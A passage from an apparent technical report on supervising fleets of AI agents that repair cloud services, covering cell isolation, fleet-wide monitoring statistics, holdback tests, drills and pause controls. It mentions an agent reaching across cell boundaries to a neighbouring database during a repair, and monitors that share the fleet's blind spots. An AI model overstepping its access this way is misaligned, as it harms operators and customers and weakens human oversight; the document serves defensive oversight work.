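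An agent also needs to find out whether an interrupted action took effect. *UndoBench* (2026) tests recovery from such interruptions separately from an agent's skill at the original task. In a task that switched cloud traffic to a new route, one method avoided a duplicate change by checking the route before retrying. The method didn't retry in tasks where the agent had no way to check.

Automatic undo can miss harmful changes and reverse good ones. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which undo correctly reverses 18 of 20 harmful changes and wrongly reverses 2 of 20 good ones. At those rates, if only one change in twenty were harmful, about two-thirds of all reversals would undo a good change. This may be acceptable if the agent can safely try again, but not if each reversal causes another restart.

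The research review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) treats the STRATUS rule as a rollback mechanism and notes that most of the evidence for such practices comes from code repositories and test systems.

### Different models in different cells

If every cell's agent uses the same model, one blind spot in that model can lead to the same harmful repair in every cell. Using different models should make this less likely, but studies of correlated errors suggest that it helps less than it would if the models' mistakes were independent.

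Suppose all 20 cells use the same model, and in 2% of the incidents that affect every cell, it chooses a harmful repair that takes them all down. Now suppose half the cells use a second model that is equally accurate, and half of each model's mistakes happen in incidents where the other also fails. All the cells go down in 1% of incidents, and half of them go down in another 2%. The second model halves the chance of a complete outage, but the average share of cells lost per incident is still 2%.

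The second model may also be worse. If it chooses a harmful repair in 4% of incidents, and both models still fail together in 1%, the average share of cells lost rises to 3%. The company would have half as many complete outages but 50% more damage overall. That could be worthwhile for a payment network, where a complete outage is especially harmful, but not for a service whose customers can easily wait.

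Xing and Lin suggest having AI systems check their conclusions with different, independent mechanisms, but they warn that this redundancy needs more computing power, energy and infrastructure. They propose scaling the redundancy to the risk. For example, a company could have a second model review only repairs that affect several cells.

Running two models also takes more engineering work. Each needs its own tests and probably its own prompts, and each provider updates its models on its own schedule. Engineers have to learn how both tend to fail. Using two models also doesn't help when both follow the same bad runbook or receive the same false reading.

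A cheaper way to add variety is to introduce each new version of a model one cell at a time, as Amazon does with code. Operators can compare the updated cells with the rest, and a new blind spot can't affect the whole fleet on the first day. Once the update is complete, though, all the cells run the same version again. An operator that wants lasting variety without a second model could use a simple script instead of the model in a few cells, or have people handle repairs there.

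### What defeats isolation

Cells often share dependencies that their diagrams don't show. Like the expired certificate in the checkout example, a failure in a shared login system can take down every cell at once.

| What the cells share | How one fault reaches all of them | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cell router | Requests can't find their cell | Keep the router simple and its list of cells in memory |
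| Control plane | One bad command changes every cell | Change one cell at a time |
| Identity system | Servers and agents can't log in | Run separate copies, and let existing credentials last through a short outage |
| Alert source | One false alarm sets off every agent | Add an independent check in each cell |
| Model provider | Every agent stops, or an update changes them all | Use another provider or a script in some cells |

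The router is the hardest of these to divide, because some component has to map customers to cells. AWS calls it a single point of failure and advises operators to put as little logic in it as possible. The control plane, which creates cells and moves customers between them, is more complicated and so more likely to fail. A router that keeps the mapping in memory can continue working when the control plane is down.

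Direct calls between cells are easier to overlook. If the checkout service in one cell fetches prices from another, a fault in the second can stop sales in the first. AWS warns that such dependencies can quickly remove the benefits of cells. An AI agent could add one during an incident by pointing a service at a healthy database in a neighbouring cell. The change would look like a successful repair until the neighbouring cell failed, so the agent's credentials should not work across cell boundaries.

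These remedies also have drawbacks. Longer-lasting credentials keep servers running when the identity system fails, but they also give anyone who steals them more time to use them. Independent checks in each cell can produce conflicting results, and someone has to decide which result to trust.

Staging also requires shared information, because the agents have to know whose turn it is. A central scheduler can fail, as a shared repair budget can, or a bug in it can let every cell act at once. Fixed time slots remove the need for a scheduler, but each agent would still need to see the results from earlier cells to know whether a repair had gone badly.

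## Monitoring the behaviour of the whole fleet

Staged repairs and shared budgets work only if someone can see what all the agents are doing together. In the slow database example, a dashboard for any one of the forty agents would have shown three permitted actions, each with a plausible reason. The harm appeared only when the actions of all forty were added together. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) argue in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that people have to judge such effects at the level of the whole system.

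Separate dashboards can also hide a change that affects every agent slightly. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three groups of customer-support agents each have their own monitoring system. One group passes more cases to senior staff than usual, 1.3 standard deviations above its average. The alarm threshold is 2, so its dashboard reports normal operations, as do the other two. Suppose all three groups had been 1.3 standard deviations above average in the same week. If their ordinary variation is independent, the combined change is 1.3 × √3 = 2.25 standard deviations, which would set off an alarm that monitored the three groups together.

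### A common log of actions

Adding up the agents' actions requires one log in which every agent's entries have the same format. The example entry comes from the slow database incident.

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Checkout agent, with its model and prompt versions | Shows whether the agents that acted together share a model |
| Signal | Latency alert, based on readings from 2:00 to 2:02 | Shows which agents reacted to the same reading, and how old it was |
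| Action | Restart | Lets engineers count similar actions |
| Target | Checkout service, which uses the main database | Connects actions on different services that load the same resource |
| Time | Proposed 2:05:10, started 2:05:12, finished 2:05:40 | Shows which actions overlapped |
| Result | Response time five minutes later | Shows whether the repair helped |

The target field takes the most work to fill in, because an agent that restarts the checkout service may have no record that search uses the same database. The operator has to keep a list of what each service depends on and add it to the log automatically.

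The log should also include decisions not to act. If twenty of forty agents restart after an alert, an engineer needs to know whether the other twenty saw the alert and waited or never received it. And the agents' clocks have to agree, because a one-minute error could make simultaneous restarts look like separate ones.

None of this requires access to a language model's internals. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), a study of the AI-agent social network Moltbook, measured collective patterns from activity data while treating each agent as a black box.

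Keeping such a log is much harder when the agents belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues suggest that a platform operator could monitor the graph of interactions between participants, but agents on the open internet interact without a shared platform, and methods for monitoring whole populations are at an early stage. The graph would also have to include the resources agents share, because a graph of messages alone would miss the forty agents in the slow database example, which never contacted each other.

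### Measures and a worked example

Suppose four agents can each restart a service once a minute, and their shared database can tolerate two restarts a minute. The table gives ten minutes of log entries for three fleets.

| Agent | Spread fleet restarts in minutes | Synchronised fleet restarts in minutes | Constant fleet restarts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 6 | 3 and 8 | Every minute but 1 |
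| B | 2 and 7 | 3 and 8 | Every minute but 3 |
| C | 4 and 9 | 3 and 8 | Every minute but 6 |
| D | 5 and 10 | 3 and 9 | Every minute but 8 |

Every agent in the spread and synchronised fleets restarts its service twice, so their individual dashboards would look almost identical. Four measures of the whole fleet give these results:

| Measure | Spread | Synchronised | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
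| Minutes above the tolerance of two | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Variance-to-mean ratio of restarts per minute | 0.20 | 2.45 | 0.07 |
| Average correlation between pairs | −0.25 | 0.69 | −0.11 |
| Effective diversity, out of 4 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

The number of actions compared with the number the system can tolerate is the only measure that directly concerns harm. It needs a sliding window because the effects of a restart last longer than the restart. In the synchronised fleet, three agents restart their services in minute 8 and the fourth does so in minute 9. If a cache takes a minute to refill, all four services may be loading the database at once, even though no single minute contains all four of these restarts.

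The variance-to-mean ratio shows how much the agents' actions bunch together. If each agent acts with probability p, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − p, or 0.8 for the spread and synchronised fleets. From the variance formula, the ratio for agents that all act equally often is

(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation between pairs. For the synchronised fleet that is 0.8 × (1 + 3 × 0.69), or about 2.45. The ratio therefore gives the same information as the average correlation, but an operator can calculate it from the total number of actions alone. The individual correlations show which agents move together, such as A, B and C here.

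Mori and Johnson combine the correlations into an index of effective diversity,

S = N²/Σρ²,

where the sum covers every ordered pair of agents, including each agent paired with itself. S is N if no two agents' actions are correlated and 1 if they are all perfectly correlated.

The constant fleet has the highest diversity of the three, although it exceeds the database's tolerance in every minute. Its agents act almost all the time, and the index depends only on the few minutes when they don't. In Mori and Johnson's El Farol experiments, the three optimists that overloaded the system in 89% of rounds had an S of about 2.98 out of 3, higher than the 2.80 for agents that tossed coins. If an agent always acts, its correlations are undefined, and Mori and Johnson count them as zero. Three agents that all acted in every round would therefore get the maximum of 3.

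Squaring the correlations also removes their sign, so two agents that always do the opposite of each other have an S of 1, the same as two clones. But taking turns is ideal if a standby site has room for only one of them. An operator should therefore look at S only alongside the count of actions and the sign of the correlations.

### How much data the measures need

With little data, chance correlations make independent agents look alike. A fleet of 100 independent agents should have an S of 100, but the measured S would typically be about 8 with ten minutes of data and about 91 with 1,000 minutes.

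A weak correlation between agents is much easier to detect in the total number acting each minute than in any one pair. Suppose 100 agents each act in 10% of minutes, with a steady correlation of 0.01 between every pair. The variance of the total is then almost double what it would be if the agents acted independently. About 40 minutes of data would give a 90% chance of detecting the correlation, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting it between two particular agents would take about two months of data.

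However, the correlation between agents' responses is rarely constant, and quiet periods reveal little about it. The twenty restarts at 2:05 overloaded the database within two seconds, before anyone could have calculated a correlation. A count of agents' actions can catch such a burst in time only if it includes proposed actions and the surrounding software briefly holds each action before running it.

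### Rising autocorrelation as an early warning

Some researchers look for signs that a system is becoming unstable before it fails. As a system approaches a tipping point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down. Each reading then resembles the previous one more closely, so the correlation between successive readings, called lag-1 autocorrelation, rises toward 1. The variance usually rises too.

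The length of a server's queue can change more slowly as the server gets busier. If 1,600 requests are waiting at a server that completes 1,000 a second, the queue empties in 2.7 seconds when 400 new requests arrive each second, but takes 16 seconds when 900 arrive.

A fleet that overcorrects can produce the opposite pattern. The table uses the model of autoscalers that each correct 15% of a shortfall after a one-round delay, with a small random disturbance added each round. In this model, the lag-1 autocorrelation is 1/(1 + g), where g is the fleet's total gain.

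| Autoscalers | Gain | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Autocorrelation three rounds apart | Variance, relative to the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.69 | −0.07 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.53 | −0.85 | 7.3 |

A seventh autoscaler makes the fleet unstable, yet lag-1 autocorrelation falls until that point. An operator who watched only for a rise in it would think the fleet was getting safer. The clearest warning is the strongly negative correlation between readings three rounds apart, because the shortage turns into a surplus about every three rounds.

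#### Evidence from lakes, beehives and power grids

The evidence comes mostly from outside computing. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, reviewed 229 papers that applied early-warning signals to real data. About 68% reported success and 3.4% reported failure. Dakos and colleagues caution that most of these studies looked back at changes already known to have happened, and that journals tend to favour positive results.

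Evidence from lakes on early warning signals is mixed. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the lake's ecosystem changed. But O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded that *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

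A better test is whether the signals distinguish systems that fail from systems that don't. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared five beehives that collapsed after a mite infestation with five that survived. They calculated the chance that a collapsing hive would show a stronger warning than a surviving one, which would be 50% for a useless signal. For autocorrelation, it was 48% with daily temperatures and 38% with readings every 20 minutes. For a falling average temperature, it was 57% and 66% respectively. Ten hives are too few for precise estimates, but in simulations the standard signals needed about four years of data to become reliable.

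*Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013) found that, in three small simulated power grids, autocorrelation rose early enough to be useful in only a few variables. The variance of voltage at the points where customers draw power was a more consistent warning.

These signals can also appear when nothing is wrong. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show them but never reach a tipping point. A busy queue with no retries probably behaves similarly. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), changing patterns of correlated noise can raise both variance and autocorrelation. The strong daily patterns in web traffic may have the same effect.

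The lack of a signal also doesn't show that a system is safe. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable parts of a system can hide the slowdown in an unstable part. The method also assumes that the system approaches the tipping point gradually, but the engineering errors that trigger many metastable failures often happen suddenly. Autocorrelation seems useful for finding services to investigate, but too unreliable to use for stopping a fleet automatically.

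### Tests for coordination among language models

Recent tests look for coordination that simple correlations might miss. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten agents guess whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the group's total was too high or too low. If they all adjust their guesses in the same way, the total swings back and forth, much as capacity does when ten autoscalers respond to the same load signal.

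One of Riedl's tests uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X now; V next),

where V is the group's error, X is one agent's guess, and the sum covers all the agents. A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate predictions are added up.

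Riedl then shuffled the data to find out what scores would occur without coordination. Only about 3.5% of the 600 groups had a score that would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, which is fewer than chance alone would produce. The evidence became very strong only when Riedl combined the results of all the groups, presumably because many of them had moderately high scores. An operator with only one fleet could not combine results in this way.

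The test is also poor at detecting agents that all do the same thing. Synchronised or cloned agents provide only redundant information, which lowers the score (Riedl and Rosas, 2026, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*). Suppose ten clones all restart their services every other round. The group's current behaviour gives one bit of information about the next round, but so does each clone's, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9 even though the clones are perfectly synchronised. A full breakdown into shared, unique and joint information would separate these cases, but Riedl and Rosas note that the calculation is intractable for six or more agents.

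The shuffling is useful without the information theory. One of Riedl's versions shifts each agent's record in time, which preserves that agent's pattern of activity but breaks its alignment with the others. In the synchronised fleet, all four agents restarted in minute 3. If an engineer shifted each agent's record by a random number of minutes, wrapping the end round to the start, all four would restart together in 1.6% of cases. Ten minutes of data can show that these agents' timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

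### Holding back some of the agents

A correlation doesn't show whether the agents are right to act together. If a bad software release has broken every copy of a service, all the agents should reverse it. To find out whether a common response is helping or worsening the signal that triggered it, an operator can randomly hold back some of the agents and compare the results.

The comparison must be between parts of the system that don't share the resource at risk. In the slow database example, if a random half of the twenty restarts had gone ahead, those ten would have been enough to keep the database overloaded. Every service would then have been slow, whether or not its agent had acted. An engineer comparing the two groups would find no difference and might conclude that the restarts were harmless.

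Suppose instead that the system has 20 cells, each with its own database, and the same alert fires in all of them. The operator lets every agent act in ten randomly chosen cells and none act in the other ten. Five minutes later, pages take 3 seconds to load on average where the agents acted and 1.2 seconds where they didn't. If the standard deviation of load times across cells is normally about half a second, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.22 seconds, so the repairs almost certainly made pages slower. A difference of 0.2 seconds would be too small to detect in one incident but would probably become clear after about ten.

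If the repair was right, customers in the held-back cells have to wait for it, so an operator shouldn't hold agents back when the fault is destroying data.

A gentler method is to change every action slightly. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes adding small random amounts to an automated system's outputs and checking whether its later outputs change in response. Such a response indicates feedback, because the random amounts can't affect later outputs in any other way.

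An operator could use this to measure the gain of a group of autoscalers without knowing how many there are. For example, software could add a few servers to the group's total order in some rounds and subtract a few in others. With no delay, each extra server reduces the next order by g servers. The standard error of the estimate is

(standard deviation of normal orders)/(standard deviation of the added noise × √rounds).

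If normal orders vary by 10 servers and the noise by 2, the standard error after 400 rounds is 10/(2 × 20) = 0.25. That is enough to distinguish one autoscaler, with a gain of 0.15, from ten, with a combined gain of 1.5. The formula assumes independent rounds, so a real fleet would need more than 400.

Doubling the noise would give the same precision in 100 rounds, but *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out that more noise makes the live output worse. Wager and colleagues tested their method on a search engine's classifier by adding artificial feedback to old logs. They recovered the feedback's general shape, but they didn't test the method on live feedback. Small changes on a quiet day may also miss a feedback loop that starts only during an incident.

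### False alarms and monitors that share the fleet's mistakes

Suppose a monitor checks the fleet every minute, and a normal minute has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off the alarm. That produces about 43 false alarms a month. If a harmful correlated response happens once a month, only one alarm in 44 is real, and engineers will soon ignore the alarms. Requiring three unusual minutes in a row would remove most false alarms, but it would also delay the real alarm by two minutes.

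Thresholds that adjust to recent behaviour may produce fewer false alarms and shorter delays than fixed ones, according to work by Shukla cited in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). However, they can also adjust to harmful behaviour. If a nightly backup always made twenty agents restart at once, the monitor might come to treat this as normal. The limit based on what the database can tolerate should therefore stay fixed unless the database changes.

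A monitor can also be wrong for the same reason as the fleet. If it reads the same faulty health checks, it too will report that the servers need replacing. If it uses the same language model, it may approve the same bad repair. Suppose a fleet chooses a harmful repair in 2% of incidents. If the monitor's errors are independent of the fleet's and it misses 10% of these repairs, harmful repairs will get through in 0.2% of incidents. If a shared flaw makes it miss 60%, they will get through in 1.2%.

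Simple arithmetic is safer for the main alarm, since counting restarts doesn't require a diagnosis. The monitor can get its counts from the software that carries out the agents' commands and measure the effect on customers with test purchases from outside the company's network. The monitor should also run on separate infrastructure, unlike the monitoring that some customers lost in Google's June 2025 outage.

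### Rehearsing with many agents

An operator can look for these problems before an incident by running a copy of the system, introducing a fault and letting the whole fleet respond. A drill with too few agents can miss them. In the slow database example, drills with one, four and eight agents would all end in recovery. Eight simultaneous restarts bring demand to 9,600 queries a second, which the database can handle once the backup ends, but nine bring it to 10,050, just above its capacity, and the overload continues.

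Riedl's preliminary experiments also suggest that larger groups of agents succeed less often. In 7,150 games with 3 to 15 copies of GPT-4.1, each extra agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%, so going from 3 agents to 15 would reduce them by about 63%. The game is much simpler than repairing a service, but both are difficult because many agents are correcting one total. The benchmarks for repair agents don't test this, since each has only one responder.

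Simulation can narrow down which drills to run. Alvaro and colleagues released an open-source tool that calculates how long a server system should take to recover from a full queue, with or without throttling. An engineer could use it to find settings with very long recovery times, then test those with real agents. The researchers stress that the model must be calibrated to the system to give accurate numbers. It also assumes that clients follow fixed retry rules, so someone would have to add the agents' choices to the model.

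Because AI agents can respond differently each time, one successful drill is weak evidence. If a harmful joint response occurs in 1% of incidents, an operator needs about 300 drills for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The drills should also include failures in what the agents share, such as a false alert sent to all of them and an outage at the model provider.

### Pausing the fleet

A person who has to stop the fleet needs to know which resource is in danger, which agents are acting on it and which of their actions are unfinished. The stop control should block commands in the software around the agents, because asking forty agents to stop would depend on each one reading and following the request, perhaps while their model provider is overloaded. The person on duty also needs authority to use the control without first finding a manager.

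A pause can cover only some actions and systems. In the slow database example, an engineer could block restarts and new servers for services on that database while still letting agents read logs and repair other systems. Sending every blocked action to a person for approval would be less useful, because the requests could pile up as they did at Waymo. The open research problems that Xing and Lin list for systems of AI agents include interrupt signals that override individual agents and fallback behaviour that is simpler and more cautious.

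Automatic pauses are more practical if they are short. If a fleet makes 100 useful repairs a day and each of the 43 monthly false alarms pauses it for ten minutes, the pauses add up to about seven hours a month and delay about 30 of 3,000 repairs. Preventing one serious outage could justify that delay, but not if one of the delayed repairs would have stopped an attacker.

Pausing every agent at once is itself a correlated action. If each of forty agents has just taken one of its service's ten servers offline for repair, an immediate stop leaves every service without a tenth of its capacity until someone brings the servers back online. It is usually safer to block new actions and let unfinished ones reach a planned stopping point, unless continuing would cause more damage.

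The fleet can also stop by accident. An operator might program agents to stop whenever they lose contact with the pause control, so that a network fault can't leave them running unsupervised. But a fault in the control would then stop all of them at once, just as Facebook's DNS sites all withdrew from the internet when they lost contact with its data centres. A compromise is to let agents that lose contact continue with a short list of low-risk repairs for a limited time.

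Restarting the fleet needs as much care as stopping it. When the pause ends, forty agents may find the same old alerts and respond together. Before the restart, the operator should clear the alerts that no longer apply and make the agents take new readings. If two agents then resume each minute, the whole fleet is running again in 20 minutes, and an engineer can halt the restart after the first few agents if the database slows down again.
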